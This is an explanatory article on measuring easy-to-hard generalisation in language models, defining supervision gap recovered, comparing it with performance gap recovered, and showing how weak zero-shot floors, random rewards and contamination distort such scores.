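# Measuring easy-to-hard generalisation: supervision gap recovered and related scores

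## Why models are trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To make it good at a particular task, developers usually train it further on questions that each come with a label, the answer a person has marked as correct. Easy-to-hard generalisation is how well a model does on hard questions when this further training used only easy ones. Researchers measure it because correct labels for hard questions are scarce, and some future questions may be too hard for anyone to label correctly.

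Reliable labels for hard questions are scarce partly because experts' time is expensive and partly because experts make mistakes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point to specialised physics problems that people who hold or are working towards a PhD get wrong as often as 40% of the time, so a model trained on their labels would be trained partly on mistakes.

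Audits of benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models, have found many faulty questions and reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written to be hard for experts. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, could confirm only 668 as released, repaired another 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689 after two rounds of expert review. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 98 physics questions from the same exam, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed at every attempt. The physicists blamed a faulty question or reference answer in 86 cases and the model in 8. Because the sample included only apparent failures, 86 in 98 is not the error rate of the whole exam. For another physics benchmark, CritPt, the team reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems because it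 could not find enough experts in the right subfields.

The claim that hard questions have worse labels holds best near the limit of what experts know, and only loosely at lower levels of difficulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions in each subject of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Across mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, they found 10 flawed questions out of 500 at high-school level and 31 out of 500 at college level. But 25 of those 31 were in college chemistry, where some of the flaws arose because software had split the original questions in the wrong places. Without chemistry, the college questions are, if anything, slightly cleaner than the high-school ones. Easy questions can also be faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025)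 threw out 26 of the 300 grade-school mathematics problems they checked because the wording was defective.

Easy-to-hard generalisation is relevant to AI safety because models may come to work on problems that no person can check. People would then have to train them on something else, and easier problems of the same kind are an obvious candidate. This is part of scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people struggle to judge its output.

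Nobody can score a model on questions without known answers, so researchers use questions that people have already answered as a stand-in. They sort these into easy and hard, train the model without the hard questions' labels, and then use those labels to score its answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that people managed to label even the "hard" questions, so results may not carry over to problems such as unsolved scientific ones.

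The easy-to-hard setup may also be easier than real tasks in less obvious ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard datasets lack features that make real tasks difficult. In one of their tests, a method had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options, while the prompt described a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tried, which included easy-to-hard training, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

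### The experiment

The design that Hase and colleagues used compares three versions of one model on the same kind of test. They begin with a base model, meaning one that has had only its original training on text, and a dataset sorted by a hardness measure, the rule that decides which questions count as easy and which as hard. They then score the model on hard questions three times:

1. with no training examples at all, which gives the zero-shot floor;
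2. after training on easy questions only, which gives the easy-trained score;
3. after training on correctly labelled hard questions, which gives the hard-trained ceiling.

The third version would be unavailable in the situation the experiment imitates. It shows how much good labels for the hard questions would have helped.

The questions came from four datasets. ARC consists of science questions from American schools. MMLU-STEM-5 is the part of MMLU that covers the five subjects listed above. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. The table gives one easy and one hard cutoff for each dataset, and questions between the two count as medium.

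| Dataset | Questions | Easy | Hard | Hard questions available for testing | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4,521 | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 1,588 | 25% |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 1,746 | high school | college | 603 | 25% |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 427 | 53.9% |
| GSM8K | 8,792 | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 333 | 0% |

The last column shows the score from random guessing on the multiple-choice sets, and from always giving the more common answer on StrategyQA. GSM8K has no answer options to guess from.

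The questions called "hard" here vary widely in difficulty. One of the harder GSM8K problems is to find the yearly cost of a driver who takes a man to work, 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks, at $2 a mile plus a $150 monthly bonus. Calculating the answer, $31,800, takes up to eight steps, each easy on its own.

Grade level and number of reasoning steps are two of the study's seven hardness measures, though no dataset has all seven. Two others are an expert's rating from 1 to 3 and the kind of thinking required, on a five-step scale from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument. Two more are the number of words in the question and the number of characters in the answer. The seventh, minimum description length, is based on the probability that several smaller models give to the correct answer. In its full form, it averages over versions of those models trained on increasing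 amounts of data. For the word and character counts and minimum description length, Hase and colleagues set the cutoffs for easy and hard at the 30th and 70th percentiles.

The measures of difficulty agree little with one another. A question with a high grade level may be short or require only recall. Yet the model's accuracy fell as questions got harder by nearly every measure, so each seems to capture a real aspect of difficulty. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimate difficulty solely from the answers of thousands of models and find that their estimates agree little with most human measures.

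### Three ways of fitting the model

Hase and colleagues use "training" loosely to cover three different procedures, only one of which changes how the model itself processes text.

In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt before the test question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hase and colleagues used ten examples for ARC and MMLU-STEM-5 and eight for the other two datasets. For multiple-choice questions, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They illustrate this with a college computer-science question whose correct answer is 3. Without examples, the model gave the highest probability, 32.3%, to the answer 1. With four high-school examples in the prompt, it gave 27.1% to the answer 3, just ahead of 26.7% for the answer 2.

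A linear probe is a small classifier that works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For each option, the researchers give the model the question followed by that option and record the resulting list, z. The probe multiplies each number in z by a learned weight and adds up the products. The option with the highest total is the probe's answer. Training changes only the probe's weights.

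QLoRA is a low-memory form of fine-tuning, which means training a model further. It compresses and freezes the original model, then trains a small set of added parameters that modify its calculations. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the researchers mostly used worked solutions with both in-context learning and QLoRA, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Every training set for the probe and for QLoRA had just 160 questions because hard questions are scarce. MMLU-STEM-5 has only 603 at college level, and any used for training can't be used for testing. The result depends on which questions are used for training, so Hase and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random selections.

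The 2024 study mainly used Llama-2-70b, which Meta released in 2023, and ran checks on smaller Llama-2 models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. These models are old. Llama-2-70b solved 56% of GSM8K problems when given eight random examples, while Vendrow and colleagues note that leading models solved about 95% by early 2025. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues measured 78.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that remained after their audit. College science questions like those in MMLU are no longer near the limit of what models can do. The 2024 study matters here because it introduced a score and a way to run the comparison, but its figures don't describe current systems.

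### Accuracy, AUROC and margins of error

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. A model that gets 330 out of 600 right has an accuracy of 55%. The score doesn't depend on how narrowly the model chose each answer, so the computer-science question above counts as fully correct even though the right answer led by only 0.4 percentage points.

When an easy-to-hard study has the model judge statements as true or false, researchers often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one, as Google's *Classification* lesson explains. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so AUROC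 is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5, however many true and false statements the test contains. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then had it separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Either score would come out somewhat differently on another set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. On that view the observed accuracy is an estimate of the accuracy the model would have on the whole population, and the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's miss. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

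SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.55 and n = 600, the standard error is about 0.020, or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 51% to 59%. The 95% means that if researchers drew many fresh sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. With the 333 hard questions of GSM8K, an accuracy of 55% would have a margin of error of more than 5 points either way.

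The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and it accounts for chance variation in which questions are on the test but not in which examples were used for training. It also needs a fairly large test. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) warn against using this type of interval with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### An invented example

The rest of the discussion uses a made-up example in which a base model answers 48% of hard test questions correctly with no training examples, 55% after training on easy questions, and 58% after training on hard questions. Scores of this size are realistic. On MMLU-STEM-5, with easy and hard questions combined, Llama-2-70b went from 48% without examples to 57% with ten random ones.

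| Version of the model | Symbol | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot floor | U | 48% |
| Easy-trained score | E | 55% |
| Hard-trained ceiling | H | 58% |

Training on easy questions gained 7 points, compared with 10 for training on hard questions. Hase and colleagues summarise such results with supervision gap recovered (SGR), the gain from easy training divided by the gain from hard training. Here, SGR is 0.70.

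## How supervision gap recovered is calculated and read

Supervision gap recovered is the fraction

SGR = (E − U) / (H − U),

where U is the zero-shot floor, E the easy-trained score and H the hard-trained ceiling, all on hard test questions. The denominator, H − U, is called the supervision gap, D.

For the invented model, SGR is (55 − 48)/(58 − 48) = 7/10, or 70%.

SGR is a ratio of two score differences, so it has no units, and it stays the same if all three scores are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same factor. Error rates give the same answer as accuracies. The invented model gets 52%, 45% and 42% of the questions wrong, and (52 − 45)/(52 − 42) is again 0.70. The usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests also leaves SGR unchanged. Replacing accuracy with AUROC can change it, because changes in AUROC aren't proportional to changes in accuracy.

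### From below 0 to above 1

SGR is 0 when the easy-trained model scores at the floor and 1 when it scores at the ceiling. In the table, the floor is 48% and the ceiling is 58%, so each point of accuracy adds 0.1 to SGR. Only the easy-trained model's score changes between rows.

| Easy-trained score | SGR | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.30 | Training on easy questions made the model worse than no training |
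| 48% | 0 | Training on easy questions gained nothing |
| 55% | 0.70 | Training on easy questions gained 70% of what hard questions would have |
| 58% | 1 | Easy questions worked as well as hard ones |
| 60% | 1.20 | Easy questions worked better than hard ones |

A value above 1 can be valid, because the "ceiling" is only the score that one model reached after one kind of training, and other training can exceed it. These readings assume that the ceiling is higher than the floor. If training on hard questions lowers the score below the floor, the denominator is negative and the sign of the result flips.

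The formula can also start from the shortfall, H − E, which is what the model loses by training on easy instead of hard questions. The gain from easy training equals the whole gap minus the shortfall:

E − U = (H − U) − (H − E).

Dividing both sides by H − U gives

SGR = 1 − (H − E) / (H − U).

The invented model falls 3 points short across a gap of 10, so SGR is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70, as before. This form makes it easier to see that a high SGR can come from a small shortfall or a large gap. The same 3-point shortfall would give 0.90 if the gap were 30 points and 0.25 if it were 4.

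### What Hase and colleagues found

For Llama-2-70b with in-context learning, Hase and colleagues report SGR between about 70% and 100% for every main combination of dataset and hardness measure. Several of these point estimates are very uncertain, especially on the datasets with few hard questions.

| Dataset | Hardness measure | SGR, hard test questions | SGR, all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
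| ARC | School grade | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking required | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | High school or college | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| StrategyQA | Number of facts to combine | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Easy examples did about as well as hard ones on the two sets of science questions. The two lower figures come from the datasets where a harder question is one with more steps. Only the column for hard test questions measures easy-to-hard generalisation. On GSM8K, most of the loss on hard problems doesn't show in the last column, because easy examples did better than hard ones on the easy and medium problems.

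When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model with QLoRA instead, SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU-STEM-5 and StrategyQA, but again looked worse on GSM8K. They suggest that a little training on easy examples draws out knowledge the model already has, and that examples of any difficulty do this about equally well. They couldn't rule out another explanation, that some of the test questions were in the models' original training data. Qwen-72B, one of the models in their side checks, appears to have been trained on StrategyQA.

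Model size made little difference to SGR. On MMLU-STEM-5, SGR was near 100% for the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so at each size high-school examples helped about as much as college ones. The three models were not necessarily equally good at college science, because each model's SGR depends on its own floor and ceiling.

The distance between the training and test questions mattered more. Hase and colleagues kept the college questions as the test and replaced the high-school examples with ARC questions from lower school grades. SGR was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples. The drop from 97% to 74% may reflect the change of dataset as well as the easier examples. The comparison between 8th and 3rd grade avoids this problem because both sets come from ARC.

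The drop in SGR from 74% to 57% probably corresponds to a small drop in accuracy. Across all of MMLU-STEM-5, ten random examples raised Llama-2-70b's score by about 8.5 percentage points. If the supervision gap on the college questions was similar, a 17-point fall in SGR amounts to roughly 1.5 points of accuracy. By that measure, the 3rd-grade questions worked strikingly well.

Kordi and colleagues are more pessimistic and dispute the claim that easy training data is enough. They found that training only on hard questions didn't carry over well to easy ones either. They estimate difficulty from models' answers and don't report SGR, so their results can't directly confirm or overturn the 70–100% range. Both studies found that generalisation weakens as the training and test questions move apart in difficulty, so a claim about "easy" training data should include how easy the data is.

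### A share of the gap, not of the accuracy

An SGR of 70% means that easy supervision achieved 70% of the ceiling's gain in accuracy over the zero-shot floor, not 70% of the ceiling's accuracy. Hase and colleagues make the two easier to confuse by describing easy supervision as "at least 70% as good" as hard supervision, which is right only if "good" refers to the points gained over the floor.

In the invented example, the easy-trained model's accuracy is 55/58, or about 95%, of the ceiling's. Seventy per cent of the ceiling's would be 40.6%, which is lower than the model's accuracy with no training.

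A high SGR can also accompany poor performance. On the hard GSM8K problems, where SGR was 0.79, Llama-2-70b scored only between 23.7% and 28.2%, whether its examples were easy, medium or hard. SGR was high because accuracy without examples was very low (4.8% zero-shot on GSM8K as a whole), so even modest accuracy with easy examples recovered most of the gain from hard ones.

Conversely, SGR can be low when a model is already good at the task. Suppose a model answers 86% of hard questions correctly without training, 88% after training on easy data and 92% after training on hard data. Its SGR is only 2/6, or 0.33. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's answers needs to know its accuracy, which can't be worked out from SGR alone.

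### How SGR differs from performance gap recovered

SGR closely resembles an older and better-known score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how well a strong model learns from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For the ceiling, they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

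PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score),

where the student is the large model trained on the weak labels. PGR is 1 if the student does as well as it would have with correct labels, and 0 if it does no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, would get 0.

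When Burns and colleagues had a GPT-2-level model supervise GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Training that also strengthened GPT-4's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is meant for weak-to-strong experiments, where the training questions may be as hard as the test questions but some of the labels are wrong. Easy-to-hard experiments use supervision gap recovered instead, because the model trains on correctly labelled questions that are easier than those on the test. This design has no weak supervisor, so a researcher who wants to calculate PGR has to add one and use its performance as the floor.

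Suppose a smaller model scores 40% on the hard questions in the invented example. The easy-trained model's PGR is then (55 − 40)/(58 − 40) = 15/18, or 0.83, while its SGR is still 0.70. The model falls 3 points short of 58% in both calculations, but the full gap is 18 points for PGR and 10 for SGR.

Hase and colleagues chose the zero-shot floor because a strong model without training can be much better than a weak model with training, as it was in their experiments. In that case, PGR counts points that the strong model would have scored without training as gains from training. These make up 8 of the 15 points in PGR's numerator in the invented example.

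Using the teacher's score as the floor can make training look useful when it harmed the student. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained large models to imitate the worked solutions of smaller ones. They report "reasoning gap recovered", which has the same form as PGR. Its floor is the small teacher's score, and its ceiling is the large model's score after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a teacher with half a billion parameters scored 32.2%. Its student, with 7 billion, scored 60.2% before training and 52.0% afterwards, so imitating the teacher lowered its score by about 8 points. The ceiling was 80.2%. The published score is (52.0 − 32.2)/(80.2 − 32.2), or 41%. With the untrained student's score as the floor, it would be (52.0 − 60.2)/(80.2 − 60.2), or −41%.

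Another of their results shows why a value above 1 needs checking. On problems from a different competition, the teacher's score, which sets the floor, was 65.0%, while the supposed ceiling was only 60.0%. Because the floor was above the ceiling, the measure ranked the students backwards. A student that scored 57.5%, worse than both, was credited with recovering 150% of the gap, while a better student, with 62.5%, was credited with 50%.

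A weak model trained for the task can also beat a strong one that hasn't been, and then PGR is the stricter of the two scores. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports enough accuracies to calculate both ratios for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B trained on easy questions. The weak model is the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, also trained on easy questions. The Quartz dataset contains questions about how one quantity affects another, and Math-MC contains multiple-choice mathematics problems.

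| Hard test questions from | 7B, no training | 3B, easy-trained | 7B, easy-trained | 7B, hard-trained | SGR | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 34.0% | 43.0% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Quartz | 56.1% | 81.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Math-MC | 26.7% | 33.0% | 49.0% | 60.9% | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Quartz has the highest SGR of the three datasets and the lowest PGR. Training on easy questions added 26 points to the 7B model's score, most of what training on hard ones added. But the 3B model had learned nearly as much from the easy questions, so the larger model finished only 1.5 points ahead of it. SGR is the right score for judging whether easy training can replace hard training, while PGR is more useful for judging whether a model can outperform a weak supervisor. Comparing an SGR from one study with a PGR from another means very little, even when both used an easy-to-hard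 split.

### How widely researchers use SGR

SGR doesn't seem to have caught on. Papers from 2025 and 2026 cite Hase and colleagues for the finding and the experimental design, but few, if any, report the ratio under its original name. PGR has become the standard score in related work on weak supervisors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes it as "a commonly adopted criterion", and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses Burns and colleagues' definition unchanged.

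Studies that report a recovered-gap ratio with an easy-to-hard split tend to use PGR. Agrawal and colleagues divide their questions into easy and hard but measure progress from the weak model's score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues made PGR the target for a team of nine AI agents that designed and ran their own experiments. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. Another of the project's datasets is an easy-to-hard split, with easy and medium programming questions for training and harder ones for a separate test. The researchers also ran the strong model with a carefully written prompt and no training, so they had what they needed for a zero-shot floor, but their main score starts from the weak model's performance.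 When they tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Similar ratios use other ceilings. In 2026 Anthropic used "safety headroom closed", the share of the distance from a baseline to a perfect score that a method covers. If perfect accuracy replaced the hard-trained model's accuracy as the ceiling in the invented example, the result would be 7/52, or 0.13. The score is lower for the same easy-trained model because the gap now includes the questions that even the hard-trained model gets wrong.

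Many easy-to-hard studies report no ratio. The 2024 paper *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trained models to judge solutions to easy mathematics problems, then used those judges to improve other models' answers to hard ones. Its main results are accuracies of 34.0% and 52.5% on a set of mathematics problems. Canavan and colleagues show each method's accuracy or AUROC beside a zero-shot baseline and a ceiling obtained with correct labels, so readers can calculate SGR themselves.

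*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning, reports a "generalization gap", which is a model's average accuracy at the difficulty levels it trained on minus its average accuracy at higher levels. This differs from both the supervision gap and the shortfall. Suppose the invented easy-trained model scores 80% on easy questions and 55% on the hard test. Its generalisation gap is 25 points, but training on hard questions would have raised its hard-test score by only 3 points. Most of the gap would remain even with the best available labels, because hard questions are harder for the hard-trained model too.

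## The zero-shot floor and how it moves the score

Supervision gap recovered can rise even when training on easy data works no better. The zero-shot floor depends on how researchers word the prompt and extract the answer, and a floor that is too low inflates the recovered share. In the table, only the floor varies, while the invented model's easy-trained score stays at 55% and its ceiling at 58%.

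| Zero-shot floor | Gain from easy training | Supervision gap | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 27 points | 30 points | 0.90 |
| 48% | 7 points | 10 points | 0.70 |
| 53% | 2 points | 5 points | 0.40 |

The shortfall is 3 points in every row, but a lower floor spreads it over a wider gap. The rate at which SGR changes as the floor rises is

dSGR/dU = −(H − E) / (H − U)².

When the zero-shot floor is near 28%, raising it by one percentage point lowers supervision gap recovered (SGR) by about 0.003. The same increase lowers SGR by about 0.03 when the floor is near 48%, and by about 0.12 when it is near 53%.

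The floor doesn't affect SGR when easy training does exactly as well as hard training, because SGR is then 1 for any floor below the ceiling. If easy training does better than hard, a worse floor lowers SGR towards 1. Hase and colleagues' estimates for hard questions in ARC and MMLU-STEM-5 were all 0.96 or higher, so a moderately better floor would change them little. Their estimates of 0.72 for StrategyQA and 0.79 for GSM8K are more sensitive to the floor.

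### What lowers a zero-shot score

A model can score badly without examples even when it has the knowledge it needs. A base model continues text, and a bare question gives it few clues about what kind of answer the researchers will mark as correct. It may give the right answer in a form that the marking program doesn't recognise, or answer at once when writing out some steps would have worked better. If training fixes these problems, the improvement counts towards the supervision gap just as new knowledge would.

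The gap varies widely between datasets. These are Llama-2-70b's scores on all test questions, first with no examples and then with eight or ten examples of mixed difficulty.

| Dataset | No examples | With examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 5.8 points |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 48.3% | 56.8% | 8.5 points |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% | 10.5 points |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% | 51.4 points |

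On the first three datasets, the zero-shot model only had to rank fixed options, so it couldn't lose marks for answering in the wrong form. On GSM8K it had to write out a solution. The zero-shot prompt had an empty template with literal placeholders such as "[step one]" and "[answer here]", followed by "Now you try!" and the real question, but no solved problems. Eight solved problems can hardly teach a model arithmetic, so most of the 51 points probably come from ability that the model already had but didn't use when given only the template.

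A better prompt template could have lowered the published SGR for GSM8K considerably. On the hard problems, the easy-trained score is 23.7% and the ceiling is 28.2%. With the whole-dataset zero-shot score of 4.8% as a rough floor, SGR is 18.9/23.4, or 0.81, close to the published 0.79. If a better prompt had raised the floor to 15%, SGR would have been 8.7/13.2, or 0.66, with the same easy-trained score.

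On StrategyQA, the zero-shot model had to choose yes or no immediately, while the trained models wrote out their reasoning first. Hase and colleagues also considered a step-by-step prompt for the zero-shot floor, but used the immediate choice because it scored higher. The comparison still mixes the effects of examples and written reasoning. Eight examples that showed only answers raised accuracy from 62.4% to 70.0%, and eight that included reasoning raised it to 72.9%. Reasoning mattered more with QLoRA, where accuracy was 66.4% without it and 75.1% with it, so more than two-thirds of the gain over the floor depended on reasoning.

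The floor matters even more if, as Hase and colleagues suggest, training mainly draws out knowledge the model already has. The supervision gap then mostly measures how much of that knowledge the zero-shot prompt leaves unused, and a better prompt might close much of the gap without any labels.

### Do the examples teach only the format?

If examples only showed the model how to answer, easy and hard ones would work equally well, and an SGR near 1 would be little evidence that easy labels are valuable. Hase and colleagues tested this possibility with prompts made of trivial questions in the same format as the real ones. They had ChatGPT write 50 such questions for MMLU and 40 for StrategyQA. One asks whether cheese, an apple, a carrot or bread is usually yellow. Each prompt contained ten of them for MMLU or eight for StrategyQA. Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B answered the hard test questions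 after these prompts, without writing out any reasoning.

Accuracy depended on which examples were in the prompt, even though all the prompts had the same format. In three of the four comparisons, the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. Hase and colleagues conclude that the format alone doesn't explain their results.

That conclusion is reasonable for the two datasets they checked, but the test doesn't show how much of the supervision gap comes from format. Measuring that would require calculating SGR with the trivial prompt as the floor. The check also leaves out GSM8K, where format probably matters most. In the same check, without written reasoning, hard examples didn't help Llama-2-70b at all on the hard StrategyQA questions, so there was no supervision gap for easy training to recover in that setting.

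Trivial examples also teach more than format, because their correct answers show the model that it should pick true answers. They can reasonably count as very easy training data. If they closed most of the gap, the result could mean either that only format mattered or that even the easiest supervision works.

### Stronger floors

Random labels help separate the effect of correct answers from the effect of format. Canavan and colleagues use a zero-shot baseline and also a prompt with several examples whose yes/no labels they assign at random. This prompt shows the format and the kind of question, but its labels carry no information about which answers are right. The difference between the score with this prompt and their correct-label ceiling measures what correct labels contribute.

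A random-label prompt may sometimes set a lower floor than a zero-shot prompt, because about half of its yes/no labels are wrong and the model may follow them closely. The risk is greater in fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the wrong labels. Researchers who use this floor should therefore report the zero-shot score as well.

Another option is to try several wordings and answer formats for the zero-shot prompt, with and without written reasoning, and keep the best. The choice should be made using easy questions, because labelled hard questions are supervision that the experiment assumes is missing, and choosing on the test questions would overstate the floor.

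The next table adds invented scores for each of these floors to the running example. The easy-trained score and ceiling are still 55% and 58%. With a real model, the order of the floors could be different.

| Floor | What the prompt contains | Score | SGR | What easy training recovers a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | The question alone | 48% | 0.70 | Everything hard training adds, including format |
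| Random labels | Real questions with random answers | 51% | 0.57 | What hard training adds beyond format and familiar questions |
| Format only | Trivial questions with correct answers | 52% | 0.50 | What hard training adds beyond a demonstration of the task |
| Tuned zero-shot | The best instructions found, no examples | 53% | 0.40 | What hard training adds beyond good instructions |

The plain floor suits a comparison with the model as released. The tuned floor is a better guide for a developer deciding whether to pay for easy labels, because they would first try a better prompt, which costs almost nothing.

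### Weak baselines in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning research shows how misleading a weak floor can be. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported better reasoning after such training. Most of them reported a score for the untrained model well below the one in its developer's own release or in a standardised evaluation. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one did when measured properly. Likely causes of the untrained models' low scores included poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling settings and tight limits on output length. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely even, because some of the developers' scores came from prompts with examples, while some of the trained models had none. They reply that training should at least help more than adding a few examples to the prompt.

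In the usual method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, also tried rewarding solutions at random and rewarding only wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 points with rewards for only wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards.

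If training on random rewards replaces easy training in the SGR formula, it recovers 21.4/29.1, or 74%, of the gap. That is within the 70–100% range that Hase and colleagues report for easy labels, even though random rewards contain no information about the right answer.

Much of this apparent recovery disappears when the untrained model is given a better prompt. In the next table, the two trained scores stay at 70.8% for random rewards and 78.5% for correct ones.

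| Prompt for the untrained model | Floor | Share recovered by random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% | 0.74 |
| Instructions from another research project | 63.2% | 0.50 |
| Meaningless placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 0.21 |

The Latin text happened to help, but Shao and colleagues note that randomly chosen text doesn't always do so. Choosing the best prompt by its score on the test questions also inflates the floor. But even the more ordinary instructions in the second row reduce the recovered share by a third. Answer format doesn't explain much of the difference. The marking program could read 79% of the answers with the default prompt and 84% with the Latin, while a fourth prompt made 93% readable but gave only 61.6% accuracy.

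Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

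Random rewards can strengthen such a habit because the training algorithm stops rewarding further increases in a piece of text's probability once it has risen by more than a set proportion, 20% in these experiments. Text with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but text with a probability of 0.85 never does, because its limit would be 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Training therefore tends to favour whatever the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance on average, though individual runs varied widely. With the limit in place, random rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models, which had no equally useful habit to strengthen.

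Later work also finds much of the gain from reinforcement learning already present in the base model. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looks at problems that a base model never solved but its trained version solved at least once. Readers compared solutions without knowing which model wrote them and identified 25 decisive steps in the trained model's work. All 25 also appeared in the base model's attempts. In 17 cases the base model stated the step without carrying it through, and in the other 8 it used the step correctly but made a mistake elsewhere.

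A common remedy is to test the trained and untrained models under identical conditions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticises studies that give the trained model more attempts per question than the base model, and cites evidence that several reported gains shrink or vanish when both models get the same number. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 16.7-point gain that became a 23.6-point loss when the models could reason at length before answering.

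A fair floor requires identical conditions before and after training, but these aren't sufficient. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default prompt before and after training, and the untrained model still scored 19 points lower than it could with another prompt. An easy-to-hard study can guard against this by repeating the easy training with random labels. If the random labels recover nearly as much of the gap as correct ones, the easy labels weren't responsible for the gain.

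### Test questions seen during pretraining

A model may also have seen the test questions in its original training data (contamination). If it can recall the answers without being given any examples, the floor rises and the gap shrinks. Suppose the invented model has memorised a random 20% of the hard test questions and answers them all correctly. Its accuracy on the other 80% is unchanged, so the floor becomes 20 + 0.8 × 48 = 58.4%. The easy-trained score becomes 64.0% and the ceiling 66.4%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, which makes the ratio noisier, but SGR is still 5.6/8 = 0.70, because contamination that helps all three versions equally scales every difference by the same factor.

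Memorisation changes SGR when it raises only some of the three scores. Suppose the invented model recalls memorised answers only after examples show it the right format. The zero-shot floor stays at 48%, while the score with easy labels rises to 64.0% and the score with hard labels rises to 66.4%. SGR is then 16/18.4, or 0.87, although the easy labels are no more useful than before.

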